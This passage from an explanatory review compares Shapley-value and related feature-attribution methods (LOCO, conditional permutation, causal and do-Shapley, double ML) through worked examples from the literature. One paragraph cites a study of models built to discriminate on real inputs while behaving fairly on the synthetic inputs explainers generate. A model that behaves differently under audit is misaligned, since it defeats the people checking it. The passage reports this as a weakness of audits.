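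Borgonovo and colleagues instead restrict the shuffling. One of their methods predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part left over, on a transformed scale that keeps values in range. This keeps the queries much closer to real data. But while the average squared change in the prediction under free shuffling is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature, under restricted shuffling it can also be zero because the other features determine this one. If a dataset held gender and an exact copy of it under another name, nothing would be left over to shuffle, and a model that decided by gender alone would get a zero for gender, which no auditor should accept.

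Rozenfeld replies that extrapolation is a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and doesn't undermine the theory of marginal values. This is partly right, because the two trees above are different functions and the marginal scores describe each of them correctly. Their predictions will differ if a clerk enters a pregnant man by mistake. But more data wouldn't help with the anaemia example, or with one from Kumar and colleagues in which a data scientist adds a third feature that is the product of the first two. Changing any one of those three features alone usually gives an impossible row. Someone who asks why this woman's predicted risk is 40% gets an answer that depends on how the model would treat men who don't exist, and it is hard to see why the woman should care about them.

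Developers can also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Dylan Slack and others built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones KernelSHAP generates, which made the models look fair in the explanations. An audit based on marginal values is therefore much more reliable when developers are careless than when they are dishonest. Users may not notice the problem either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every absent feature independently, which produces even more impossible inputs than the usual marginal version.

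### Objections to Shapley values in general

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each kind is meaningful in the right application, and that marginal values suit explanations of a model. Their reply resolves the catch-22, but some of Kumar and colleagues' objections hold even when features are independent and the two kinds of values are equal.

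One concerns models that return the product of their inputs. If the features are independent with mean zero, each gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For example, if f = x1 × x2 with x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.5, the prediction is 5 and each feature scores 2.5. But adding 1 to x1 raises the prediction by 0.5, while adding 1 to x2 raises it by 10. Equal shares are a defensible way to divide the product, since neither feature contributes anything without the other, but they don't show how sensitive the model is to each feature.

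In another example, a model has a single standard normal input and returns f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². The average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of +2 and a prediction of 2, which is the maximum. Any change in x would lower the prediction, but the person might conclude from the positive score that a higher x would raise it.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They argue that irrelevant features should score zero and relevant ones shouldn't, and they found that exact Shapley values break both rules.

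Their example has three yes-or-no inputs, with all eight combinations equally likely. The output equals x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Output | Smallest sufficient sets | Shapley values of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {x1, x2} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |

In the first row, x1 = 1, so the output comes from x2 and x3 is irrelevant, but x3 still scores 1/8. In the second row, x1 is relevant but scores 0.

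The 1/8 is easy to defend. The model uses x3 for other inputs, and the credit comes from the orders in which x3 is revealed before x1, where learning that x3 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to one prediction, so the example doesn't contradict the zero-credit property, which covers features that the model never uses.

The 0 is more troubling. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if only x2 is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only x3 is known, and the two effects cancel. The zero-credit property guarantees that an unused feature scores zero, but a zero for one person doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the feature. An auditor therefore has to look at the scores of many people. In this example, the −1/4 in the first row shows that the model uses x1.

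*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) trace these problems to the value function and keep Shapley's formula. If v(S) is set to 1 when the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise, the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the first row, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the second, as the relevance rule requires. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* acknowledges that its proposed value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. The extrapolation problem also remains, because a sufficient set has to guarantee the prediction for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur.

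### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

The view comes closest to giving practical advice when someone wants to change the model's output itself. An applicant rejected by a bank needs a better prediction from the bank's model, whatever the true causes of default are. Chen and colleagues simulated this with data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They fitted a logistic regression for default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values than when it used conditional ones.

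The test favours marginal values by design. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score equals the change in the model's output from setting that feature to its average. Kumar and colleagues point out that in other models, the effect of changing one input is only one of the many terms that a Shapley value averages. The simulated applicants could also change features in ways that real ones can't. Real applicants can't change their age, which was one of the features, and those who take a second job to raise their income may also change several other entries on the form.

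The subscription company from the previous section has a harder problem, because it wants to change what customers do. The attribution correctly describes how the model links discounts to fewer renewals, but it is wrong about how discounts affect customers. The company can't discover this by querying the model, whatever inputs it chooses, because the training data didn't include product need.

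## The view that an attribution should report associations in the data

In the hospital simulation, insulin has no effect on kidney disease, but patients who take it are more likely to have the disease, so a doctor deciding whom to test should still consider who takes insulin. Many scientific questions are also about association rather than cause. A *biomarker* is a measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that helps detect a disease or predict its course, even if it doesn't cause the disease. Researchers who look for biomarkers want an attribution to report how much information a measurement gives about the outcome, and they use the trained model only as a tool for estimating this.

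People who hold this view have good reason not to care much about any one model, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Chen and colleagues tested a consequence of this using gene activity measured in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated set and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 at every position in the list than ranking them by marginal values. If two genes are correlated and the lasso keeps only the one that doesn't affect the response, the other gets a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score.

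This was an easy test for this view because the simulated response had no hidden confounders, so every gene associated with it was either a cause or correlated with one. Chen and colleagues also point out that the elastic net, a more popular model for such data, itself spreads its weights over correlated genes.

### Total and added information

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease. If each measurement costs money, it is more useful to know whether a biomarker improves the prediction when all the others are available, or whether a cheaper set of biomarkers could replace it. We can call the information a feature provides by itself its *total information*, and the information it adds once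 the other features are known its *added information*.

A feature can carry information by itself but add none to the other features, or the reverse. A second thermometer in the same room carries nearly as much information about the temperature as the first, but adds almost nothing once the first is known. In the two-coin example, neither coin carries any information about the outcome by itself, but each one settles it once the other is known. Suppressors, such as breakfast before the glucose test, also add information without carrying any themselves.

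A common measure of added information is LOCO, which stands for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is a feature). The analyst fits the model again without the feature and checks how much worse it predicts. Let W be the feature, Z the other features, μ(W,Z) the expected outcome given all of them, and μ(Z) the expected outcome given only Z. Then

LOCO(W) = E[(μ(W,Z) − μ(Z))²]

This equals the increase in mean squared error when the best possible predictor can no longer use W. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance* that dividing this increase by the variance of Y gives the fall in R², the share of the variance that the features explain.

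To see how correlation affects the score, suppose Y = βW + γZ + ε, where W and Z are standard normal variables with correlation ρ and ε is independent noise.

1. With both features, the expected outcome is μ(W,Z) = βW + γZ.
2. With Z alone, the best guess for W is ρZ, so μ(Z) = βρZ + γZ.
3. The difference is β(W − ρZ), the part of W that Z can't predict, times its weight.
4. The variance of W − ρZ is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ², so LOCO(W) = β²(1 − ρ²).

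If the features were independent, W would score β². A correlation of ρ between W and Z multiplies this score by 1 − ρ², so at a correlation of 0.9 only 19% of it is left. If W and Z are exact copies, the score is zero however large β is.

The table gives the numbers for β = γ = 1. Z has the same scores as W, by symmetry.

| Correlation | Variance explained by both features | Explained by W alone | Added by W (LOCO) | Shapley share of W |
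|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, W alone explains 90% of what the two features explain together, but adds only 10% when the other feature is already included. At a correlation of 1, both features score zero. Both scores are correct, because either feature can be removed without loss if the other stays. But someone who removed every feature with a score of zero would remove both and lose everything the two explain.

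Verdinelli and Wasserman call this shrinkage correlation distortion. They worry that users will see a low score and conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) consider LOCO well suited to deciding which features to collect or keep, but not to describing which features carry the signal, because it counts shared signal as redundant.

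The last column comes from a conditional Shapley value that divides up accuracy instead of a single prediction. Here v(S) is the variance that the best predictor using only the features in S can explain. With two features, the formula averages the variance W explains alone and the extra variance it explains when added to Z. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that with more features, the value is a weighted average of the LOCO scores W would have in all the smaller models.

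A reader can't recover the separate values from their average. At a correlation of 0.8, W gets a score of 1.8, although the model could predict nearly as well without it. An independent feature with β² = 1.8 would get the same score, even though no other feature could replace it.

### Conditional permutation

LOCO requires training a new model for every feature, which is slow for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Conditional permutation importance keeps the original model and, like the restricted shuffling of Borgonovo and colleagues, shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features fail to predict. The score is the resulting increase in the model's error. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, recommend the method for medical studies, where researchers need to know whether a measurement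 is worth acquiring in addition to the others.

Du and colleagues prove that, for squared error and the best possible predictor, the LOCO score is exactly half of this increase. The increase is twice the LOCO score because the new value of W minus the old one is the difference between two independent prediction errors, which has variance 2(1 − ρ²), twice that of a single error.

With real data, neither the predictor nor the model of how the features depend on one another is perfect. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that the method still correctly identifies features that add nothing if either is valid.

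Ordinary permutation importance offers no such protection, and people often use it to judge both total and added information. Ewald and colleagues simulated an outcome Y = x4 + x5 + x4 × x5, plus a little noise. They made x4 a close copy of x3, and added an unrelated feature x1 with its own close copy, x2. Models that used one feature at a time correctly showed that x3, x4 and x5 carry information. LOCO and conditional permutation singled out x5. Although x4 directly determines the outcome, its LOCO score works out to about 1% of x5's, because x3 provides nearly the same information.

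Ordinary permutation missed x3, and for a linear model with interactions it also gave credit to x1 and x2. The fitted model contained the term 0.36 x1 − 0.36 x2, which nearly cancels in real rows but not after shuffling x1. Chamma and colleagues show that, for linear models, more test data doesn't remove this kind of false credit if the training data stay the same.

Practitioners don't seem to choose between these scores based on what they measure. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and others in which people from industry and science picked explanation methods mainly for superficial reasons, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their intuition.

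### What a score of zero means

The differences are clearest in the conditions under which a score is zero. Raskutti and colleagues work out which scores are zero if and only if a feature is irrelevant in a given sense. Mutual information, which appears in the table, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

| Sense in which the feature is irrelevant | Score that is zero exactly then | What a zero leaves open |
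|---|---|---|
| It is independent of the outcome | Mutual information with the outcome | It may help in combination with another feature |
| It has no information beyond the other features | Mutual information with the outcome, given the other features | It may be a copy of a strong predictor |
| The best achievable accuracy is the same without it | LOCO | It may affect something that the accuracy measure ignores |
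| The model's output never changes with it | Largest change in the output when only this feature changes | It may predict or cause the outcome in ways the model doesn't use |
| Setting it from outside never changes the outcome | Largest difference in the outcome between any two settings | It may be an excellent predictor, like insulin |

LOCO comes close to measuring the information a feature adds to the others, but it also depends on the measure of error and the kind of model. Suppose two groups have the same average income, but incomes vary more in one of them. Knowing the group doesn't reduce the squared error of a prediction, so the group's LOCO score is zero, even though a lender would want to know it. LOCO can also be positive for a feature that adds no information, if the models are too simple. If Y = x1² and the dataset also has a column x2 = x1², the second column contains nothing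 new, but a linear model does much worse without it because it can't compute squares.

A zero for added information doesn't rule out a causal effect either. In the kidney graph, smoking adds no information once hypertension is known, but getting people to stop smoking would prevent disease.

The table omits Shapley values because a feature can be irrelevant in most of these senses and still get credit. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) explains why by examining the separate terms of the Shapley formula. Suppose v(S) measures how well the features in S can predict the outcome, using a score that only an accurate estimate of the outcome's distribution given S can maximize. Then v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is zero exactly when feature i is independent of the outcome given S. Under a standard assumption that rules out coincidental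 cancellations in the causal graph, a single zero among these terms proves that the feature is neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the outcome. The Shapley value combines the terms into one sum, which doesn't show whether any of them was zero.

We can therefore conclude more from a zero than from a positive value for this kind of Shapley value. Extra information never makes the best predictor worse, so none of the terms can be negative, and the total is zero only if the feature adds nothing to any set of the others. A positive value means only that the feature adds something to at least one set.

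Ma and Tourani illustrate this with an outcome T that is the sum of three independent causes, A, B and C, plus noise. The same causes, with separate noise, also produce a variable S, which has no effect on T.

| Feature | Share of variance explained alone | Share added to the others | Shapley value | Cause of T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C (each) | 25% | 12.5% | 16.5% | Yes |
| S | 56.3% | 0% | 25.5% | No |

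S ranks first because it summarises all three causes. If only one feature can be measured, S is the right choice. But an analyst who kept the three highest-ranked features would keep S and two of the causes. Together these explain 62.5% of the variance, while A, B and C explain 75%. Ma and Tourani note that examples like this prove what can happen but not how often it does.

Scores for added information have their own practical problem because there may be very little added information to find. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, notes that added information is substantially harder to estimate than total information. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues where the useful features came in nearly identical pairs, the LOCO scores of those features were too small to distinguish from those of pure noise.

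The same happened with real data from 461 breast tumours. A random forest with 300 molecular features distinguished two types of tumour fairly well, with a discrimination score of 0.77. But half of the features had a correlation of at least 0.72 with another feature, and MinShap, which keeps the smallest term of the Shapley formula instead of averaging the terms, scored all 300 at zero. A biologist who interpreted those zeros as a lack of association would have abandoned a dataset that could help distinguish the tumour types.

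### Credit for features the model doesn't use

The main objection to conditional Shapley values is that they can give credit to a feature the model never uses, as they did with body mass index in the mortality model. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) calculates the size of this credit for the earlier model f(x1, x2) = x1. Over the whole dataset, the unused feature x2 gets ρ²/2 of the variance and x1 gets 1 − ρ²/2. When the correlation ρ is 0.8, those shares are 32% and 68%. LOCO avoids the problem here by giving 0% to x2 and 36% to x1, but it leaves 64% of the variance unassigned.

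Chen and colleagues reply that in biological discovery it doesn't matter which of several correlated genes a particular model used, because a gene the model left out may be the one worth testing in the laboratory. This argument is convincing when the model is only a means of studying the data, but it doesn't help a developer who suspects that one of the model's input columns is faulty.

Another reply is that marginal values have a worse flaw, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also criticises: they depend on predictions for cases that don't occur. The anaemia example from the previous section shows what conditional values do instead. The average predicted risk is 10.5% for everyone and 16% for women. Anyone who is pregnant is a woman, so knowing about the pregnancy alone already gives the full 40%. For the pregnant woman,

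φ_sex = ½ (16 − 10.5) + ½ (40 − 40) = 2.75

φ_pregnancy = ½ (40 − 10.5) + ½ (40 − 16) = 26.75

The calculation excludes pregnant men, so all three models get the same scores. Under the marginal version, the score for sex ranges from 1.25 to 10.

However, the scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of their mortality model, the other features' scores fell, although the model hadn't changed. Verdinelli and Wasserman give the extreme case, in which d identical features share the credit equally.

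Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that ignoring correlations can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. If a bank removes gender from its model but keeps proxies for it, the conditional score for gender shows that predictions still vary with gender. Chen and colleagues agree that conditional scores can help detect bias, but add that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, can too.

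A positive conditional score for gender doesn't prove discrimination, though. Gender would get a positive score even if the moving company's model selected applicants purely by how much they could lift, because lifting ability is correlated with gender. A second company that used lifting ability only as a stand-in for gender could have the same data, model and scores.

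## The view that a causal question needs causal assumptions

No formula that uses only the data and the model can distinguish the two moving companies. Researchers who want attributions to guide action conclude that the analyst has to supply causal assumptions, such as which features come before others or which variables affect both a feature and the outcome. They disagree about where those assumptions belong. Some build them into the attribution, while others use SHAP only to describe the model and run a separate analysis to estimate the effect of each feature they might change.

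### Putting causal knowledge into the attribution

An analyst often knows only part of the causal order, for example that age comes before education. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use this knowledge to restrict the average in Shapley's formula to orders in which known causes come before their effects. They fill in absent features from their distribution conditional on the features present.

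Take the earlier model f(x1, x2) = x1, with a correlation of 0.8 and both inputs equal to 1. If X2 causes X1, the only permitted order is X2 and then X1, so

φ_2 = v({2}) − v(∅) = 0.8 and φ_1 = v({1,2}) − v({2}) = 0.2.

The ordinary conditional scores were 0.4 and 0.6. Asymmetric values credit a root cause with everything that follows from it, and do not satisfy Shapley's rule that equal contributors get equal shares. Frye and colleagues are happy to drop that rule, because when one feature completely determines another, an analyst may prefer to credit only the cause.

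A test of the method used census data and a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The only causal assumption was that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible feature orders. Sex had a fairly small score under the ordinary average but the largest under the asymmetric one, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. About 3% of the model's accuracy was attributable to sex.

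Asymmetric values still rely on conditioning, so they can't distinguish a cause from a feature that only shares a hidden cause with it. If a hidden variable produces the correlation between X1 and X2, neither comes first in the causal order, and X2 gets the same 0.4 as under ordinary conditional values. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues replace conditioning with intervention and correctly give X2 a score of 0.

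Heskes and colleagues also split each score into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when a feature's value enters the model and the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that value shifts the distribution of the absent features. When X2 causes X1, the 0.4 that X2 receives is all indirect, because the model doesn't use X2. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

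Two days in a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington show how the methods differ. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, based on temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values attributed them mostly to the season, and causal Shapley values attributed them to both season and temperature.

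All of these scores explain the model's prediction. To explain the outcome itself, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values, which use

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

Do-Shapley values differ from causal Shapley values only in using the outcome Y instead of the prediction f(X). They therefore measure effects in the world, which somebody choosing an intervention needs to know.

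The cc-Shapley values of Martin and Haufe treat the feature under study differently from the others. For each set S of other features, they calculate

E[Y | X_i = x_i, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

and average the results with the usual Shapley weights. Here the analyst observes feature i but sets the features in S from outside. Setting a glucose reading from outside cuts its link to diabetes, so a large breakfast no longer provides an alternative explanation for it. Feature i keeps its own associations with the outcome, including those that come from confounders. cc-Shapley therefore measures association without collider bias, and its scores aren't causal effects.

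The table applies the methods to two earlier examples. The insulin column uses a model whose only input is insulin, with the invented disease rates of 30% for patients who take insulin and 10% overall. The other columns are for the patient with a glucose reading of 130 after a breakfast of 100 units of carbohydrate.

| Method | What the analyst sets from outside | Insulin | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
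| Conditional Shapley | Nothing | +0.20 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Nothing | +0.20 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Causal Shapley | All known features | +0.20 | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| do-Shapley | All known features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | Known features other than the one scored | +0.20 | 0 | −0.06 |

Causal Shapley values give breakfast even more false credit. If we set the reading to 130 for people with all sorts of breakfasts, the model still uses the reading as evidence of diabetes, and its average prediction is 0.38. Adding the fact that the breakfast was large lowers the prediction to almost zero. This correctly describes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that eating more would reduce the risk of diabetes.

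Only do-Shapley gives insulin a score of zero, because the graph has no path from insulin to kidney disease. A feature without such a path gets zero whatever the data, so the analyst has to know already that insulin does not cause kidney disease.

do-Shapley also gives glucose a score of zero, which is right for somebody planning an intervention, since tampering with a blood test cures nobody. It is no use to a doctor making a diagnosis. cc-Shapley gives that doctor a more useful answer, but its scores don't add up to the prediction minus the average. Here they sum to −0.06, although the predicted risk is 0.15 below average.

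Asymmetric values look good in this example, but Martin and Haufe found an inconsistency in them. Suppose X affects Y through a mediator M. X comes before M, so it gets credit for the information it carries about Y. If the arrows point the other way, from Y to M to X, M comes before X. X adds nothing once M is known, so it scores zero even if it is just as informative by itself.

### Experiments with cc-Shapley

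Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome, and drew 30,000 rows from each. They then measured the weight of one feature, X1, in predicting the outcome when X1 was used alone, when a second feature, X2, was also observed, and when X2 was set from outside. In models where X2 acted almost entirely as a collider, observing X2 usually moved the weight of X1 far from its value alone, while setting X2 from outside left the weight unchanged.

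The method used causal graphs that an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM inferred from the data, instead of being given the true graphs. The simulation met the algorithm's conditions (linear effects, non-normal noise and no hidden causes), but few real datasets can be relied on to meet them.

The comparison also tests only for collider bias. Its benchmark is the association between X1 and the outcome when X1 is the only predictor, and a confounder can produce that association. A method could therefore match the benchmark perfectly and still be misleading about the effect of changing X1.

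In the simulation of body mass index (BMI), the Shapley formula averages four terms for BMI: one for BMI alone, one for each of the two blood measurements, and one for both together. Setting a blood measurement from outside affects neither BMI nor diabetes, so under cc-Shapley all four terms are the same. The corrected score is therefore the risk at the patient's BMI minus the average risk. For a BMI of 35 this is about 0.27 − 0.13 = +0.14, whereas the ordinary Shapley values for high BMI were negative. The +0.14 is also a causal effect, but only because nothing in the simulation affects both BMI and diabetes, as diet might in real patients.

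Karen Sachs and colleagues published the protein data in 2005. Martin and Haufe kept eight proteins and dropped three whose place in the graph was uncertain. cc-Shapley preserved PKC's slight positive association with the target protein, which the ordinary scores had obscured. The scores for P38, which is also connected to the target through colliders, showed a similar pattern. Jnk's scores were much the same under both methods.

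The original data include experiments in which biologists intervened on particular proteins. Martin and Haufe used these data to fit the causal model behind their scores, then compared the scores with simple associations. Comparing the scores with the measured results of the interventions would have been a much stronger test of whether the scores can guide an experiment.

### Estimating one effect at a time

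Dillon and colleagues take the other approach. They leave the SHAP scores as a description of the renewal model and estimate the effect of ad spend with double machine learning, or double ML. Let T be the feature of interest, Y the outcome and W the measured confounders, and suppose that

Y = θT + g(W) + ε

where θ is the effect of one more unit of T, g is an unknown function, and ε is noise that T and W can't predict. The method has three steps:

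1. Train a model to predict T from W, and keep what is left over: T̃ = T − E[T | W].
2. Train a model to predict Y from W, and keep what is left over: Ỹ = Y − E[Y | W].
3. Regress the second remainder on the first: θ̂ = Σ T̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ T̃ᵢ².

This works because the unknown influence of the confounders, g(W), cancels out. Averaging the equation for Y among cases with the same W gives E[Y | W] = θ E[T | W] + g(W). Subtracting this from the original equation leaves Ỹ = θT̃ + ε, where the slope θ is the effect. Analysts normally train the models on one part of the data and calculate the remainders on another, so that overfitting doesn't distort the estimate.

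LOCO uses the same remainder, but its score shrinks as the features become more correlated. Double ML divides by the variance of the remainder, so its estimate doesn't shrink, but it becomes less precise. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the feature's variance remains, which makes the standard error about 2.3 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features. If the features are exact copies, no variance remains and double ML can't produce an estimate.

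In the retention simulation, Dillon and colleagues controlled for all seven other features and got a p-value of 0.85 for ad spend. If ad spend had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 85% of the time. So there was no evidence of an effect, although SHAP had ranked ad spend among the top three features. We know from the simulation's code that the effect is zero, which a high p-value alone wouldn't prove.

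The choice of controls is a causal assumption. According to the code, one more sales call adds 0.005 directly to the score that determines renewal, 0.015 through interactions with the company, and 0.018 by making the customer feel a greater need for the product. An analyst who controls for interactions leaves out the 0.015 and underestimates the call's total effect.

Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer, when in doubt, to control for a feature than to leave it out. Unnecessary controls tend to hide or split real effects, while missing controls tend to create false ones. But this advice fails for colliders. Somebody who controlled for the glucose reading when estimating the effect of breakfast on diabetes would find a protective effect that doesn't exist. Dillon and colleagues' instructions for double ML avoid this mistake by excluding controls that the feature of interest affects,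 but following them requires knowing which controls it affects.

### Hidden confounders and experiments

Double ML fails for discounts because product need isn't in the data, so neither of the method's first two models can remove its influence. Dillon and colleagues still estimated a large negative effect of discounts on renewal after controlling for every other recorded feature.

The size of the error has a simple formula. If a hidden variable U adds δU to the outcome, then with unlimited data the estimate approaches

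θ + δ × Cov(T̃, Ũ) / Var(T̃)

where Ũ is the part of U that the measured confounders can't predict. In the published code, θ is 0.05 for discounts and δ is 0.18 for product need. If we ignore the other columns, the ratio is about −6.5, because uninterested customers get bigger discounts. The estimate is then about 0.05 − 1.17, or −1.1. Columns such as monthly usage contain some information about product need, so controlling for them makes the error smaller, but not small enough to get the sign right. More customers would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

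An experiment would solve this problem. If the company assigned discounts at random, product need would no longer influence who got them. A simple comparison of renewal rates would then estimate the effect without a causal graph or a list of confounders.

The experiment would need a lot of customers, though. By a rough calculation from the code, raising the discount by 30 percentage points increases the renewal rate by less than two points. Detecting that reliably would take more than 10,000 customers in each of two groups, and the whole original dataset has 10,000. The experiment would also cover only discounts, so the company would have to run another for sales calls.

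Dillon and colleagues suggest cheaper options that use partial randomness. A company that can't randomly assign a new product feature can send a random selection of customers an email encouraging them to try it. It can also compare regions that got the feature at different times, or customers just above and below a cut-off, such as $5,000 of monthly revenue. Each option replaces the assumption of no hidden confounders with another, for example that the email affects renewal only by getting people to try the feature.

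### Dividing up the bias

Double ML returns an estimate of an effect, but doesn't show which confounders made the adjustment necessary. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use Shapley values to find out. They consider a treatment that each person either gets or doesn't, and a set of covariates recorded before treatment. For each set S of covariates, they define the bias b(S) as

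b(S) = (average treated–untreated difference after adjusting for S) − (average effect after adjusting for all covariates).

They then apply Shapley's formula with v(S) = −b(S). A covariate's score is the average reduction in bias from adding it to the adjustment set. The scores add up to b(∅), the bias of the unadjusted comparison.

In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and the treatment does nothing. Mortality is 40% among severe cases and 10% among mild ones, so 34% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients. The difference of 18 percentage points is all confounding bias, and the method gives severity a score of 18. If the records contain severity twice, under two names, each column gets 9, because the method uses Shapley values, which split credit equally among duplicates.

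Finding confounders is different from finding the covariates that best predict who gets treated or who dies. A covariate isn't a confounder if it affects only the outcome, or if it affects treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. A covariate can also matter when neither the treatment model nor the outcome model uses it. Brockschmidt and colleagues describe a case in which one measurement determines treatment, another determines the outcome, and both are noisy versions of a third. Adjusting for the third removes the association between the first two, so the third can have a high ConfoundingSHAP score even if ordinary SHAP gives it zero in models of treatment and outcome.

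In simulations with 17 covariates, the five true confounders ranked in the top five across ten random seeds. Another test used data from ACTG, a randomised trial of HIV treatments. When Brockschmidt and colleagues altered the treatments and outcomes to introduce confounding, the covariates responsible got the largest scores. With the original treatments, which the trial had assigned at random, the scores were correctly close to zero.

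They also applied the method to a study of critically ill patients, some of whom received a heart catheter in their first 24 hours of intensive care. The method identified a standard score of how ill a patient was on arrival as one of the main confounders of the catheter's effect on 30-day mortality, and it gave the patient's ID number a score close to zero. Both results are plausible, but nobody knows the true confounders in this study, and giving an ID number a low score is an easy test.

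ConfoundingSHAP can't detect hidden confounding, because it treats the estimate that adjusts for all recorded covariates as correct. For the subscription company's discounts, that estimate would still have the wrong sign. The method would divide up only the bias that the recorded columns remove, without revealing the rest. A score of zero is also ambiguous, since a covariate may increase the bias in some adjustment sets and reduce it by as much in others.

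### When the graph is unknown or wrong

The most common objection to causal attributions is that nobody has the causal graph. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features, that a full causal model is exceedingly rare, and that algorithms for discovering graphs vary greatly in performance. They reply that partial knowledge is enough for asymmetric values, as with the four features in the census data. Heskes and colleagues also need only a partial order, plus a judgement about whether the features in each group that the order doesn't separate affect one another or share a hidden cause. For the bicycle data, they assumed that the date affects the weather and that the weather variables affect one another.

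A method that requires less causal knowledge is easier to use, but its answers aren't necessarily right. In the example with f(x1, x2) = x1, asymmetric values depend on the direction of the arrow, as causal Shapley values do. Reversing the arrow changes the score of X2 from 0.8 to 0.

Adding an arrow can change asymmetric values even when the arrow has no strength. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. When the output is 1, each coin scores 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow with zero effect from the first coin to the second, the distribution of the coins and their causal Shapley values don't change. But the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, because the first coin is now always added first, when it is uninformative. An analyst who isn't sure of the order should therefore prefer causal Shapley values, or at least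 calculate the scores under every plausible order.

There is much less evidence about how errors in larger graphs affect the scores, which is a serious gap for methods whose answers depend on the graph. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that their estimates are sensitive to a wrong graph. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that future work could investigate this sensitivity.

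Dillon and colleagues point out that reading an ordinary SHAP ranking as a list of causes also requires assumptions, namely that the features are independent of one another and of every hidden confounder. Those assumptions are usually less realistic than a carefully drawn graph, and people rarely write them down. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is safer to do without causal assumptions, but it is not a reason to trust the particular graph behind a particular score.

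### When the data can't settle an effect

Even a correct graph may not be enough. Causal researchers call an effect *identifiable* if the graph and the distribution of the recorded data together determine it. Parafita and colleagues give the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority, where age also affects education. The effect of education is identifiable because one can compare people of the same age and then average over ages:

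E[salary | do(education = e)] = Σ_a P(age = a) × E[salary | education = e, age = a]

This formula can't be used if the data have no column for age. The data would then be equally consistent with a large effect of education and with no effect. But a hidden confounder doesn't always make an effect unidentifiable, because some graphs with hidden confounders allow other formulas.

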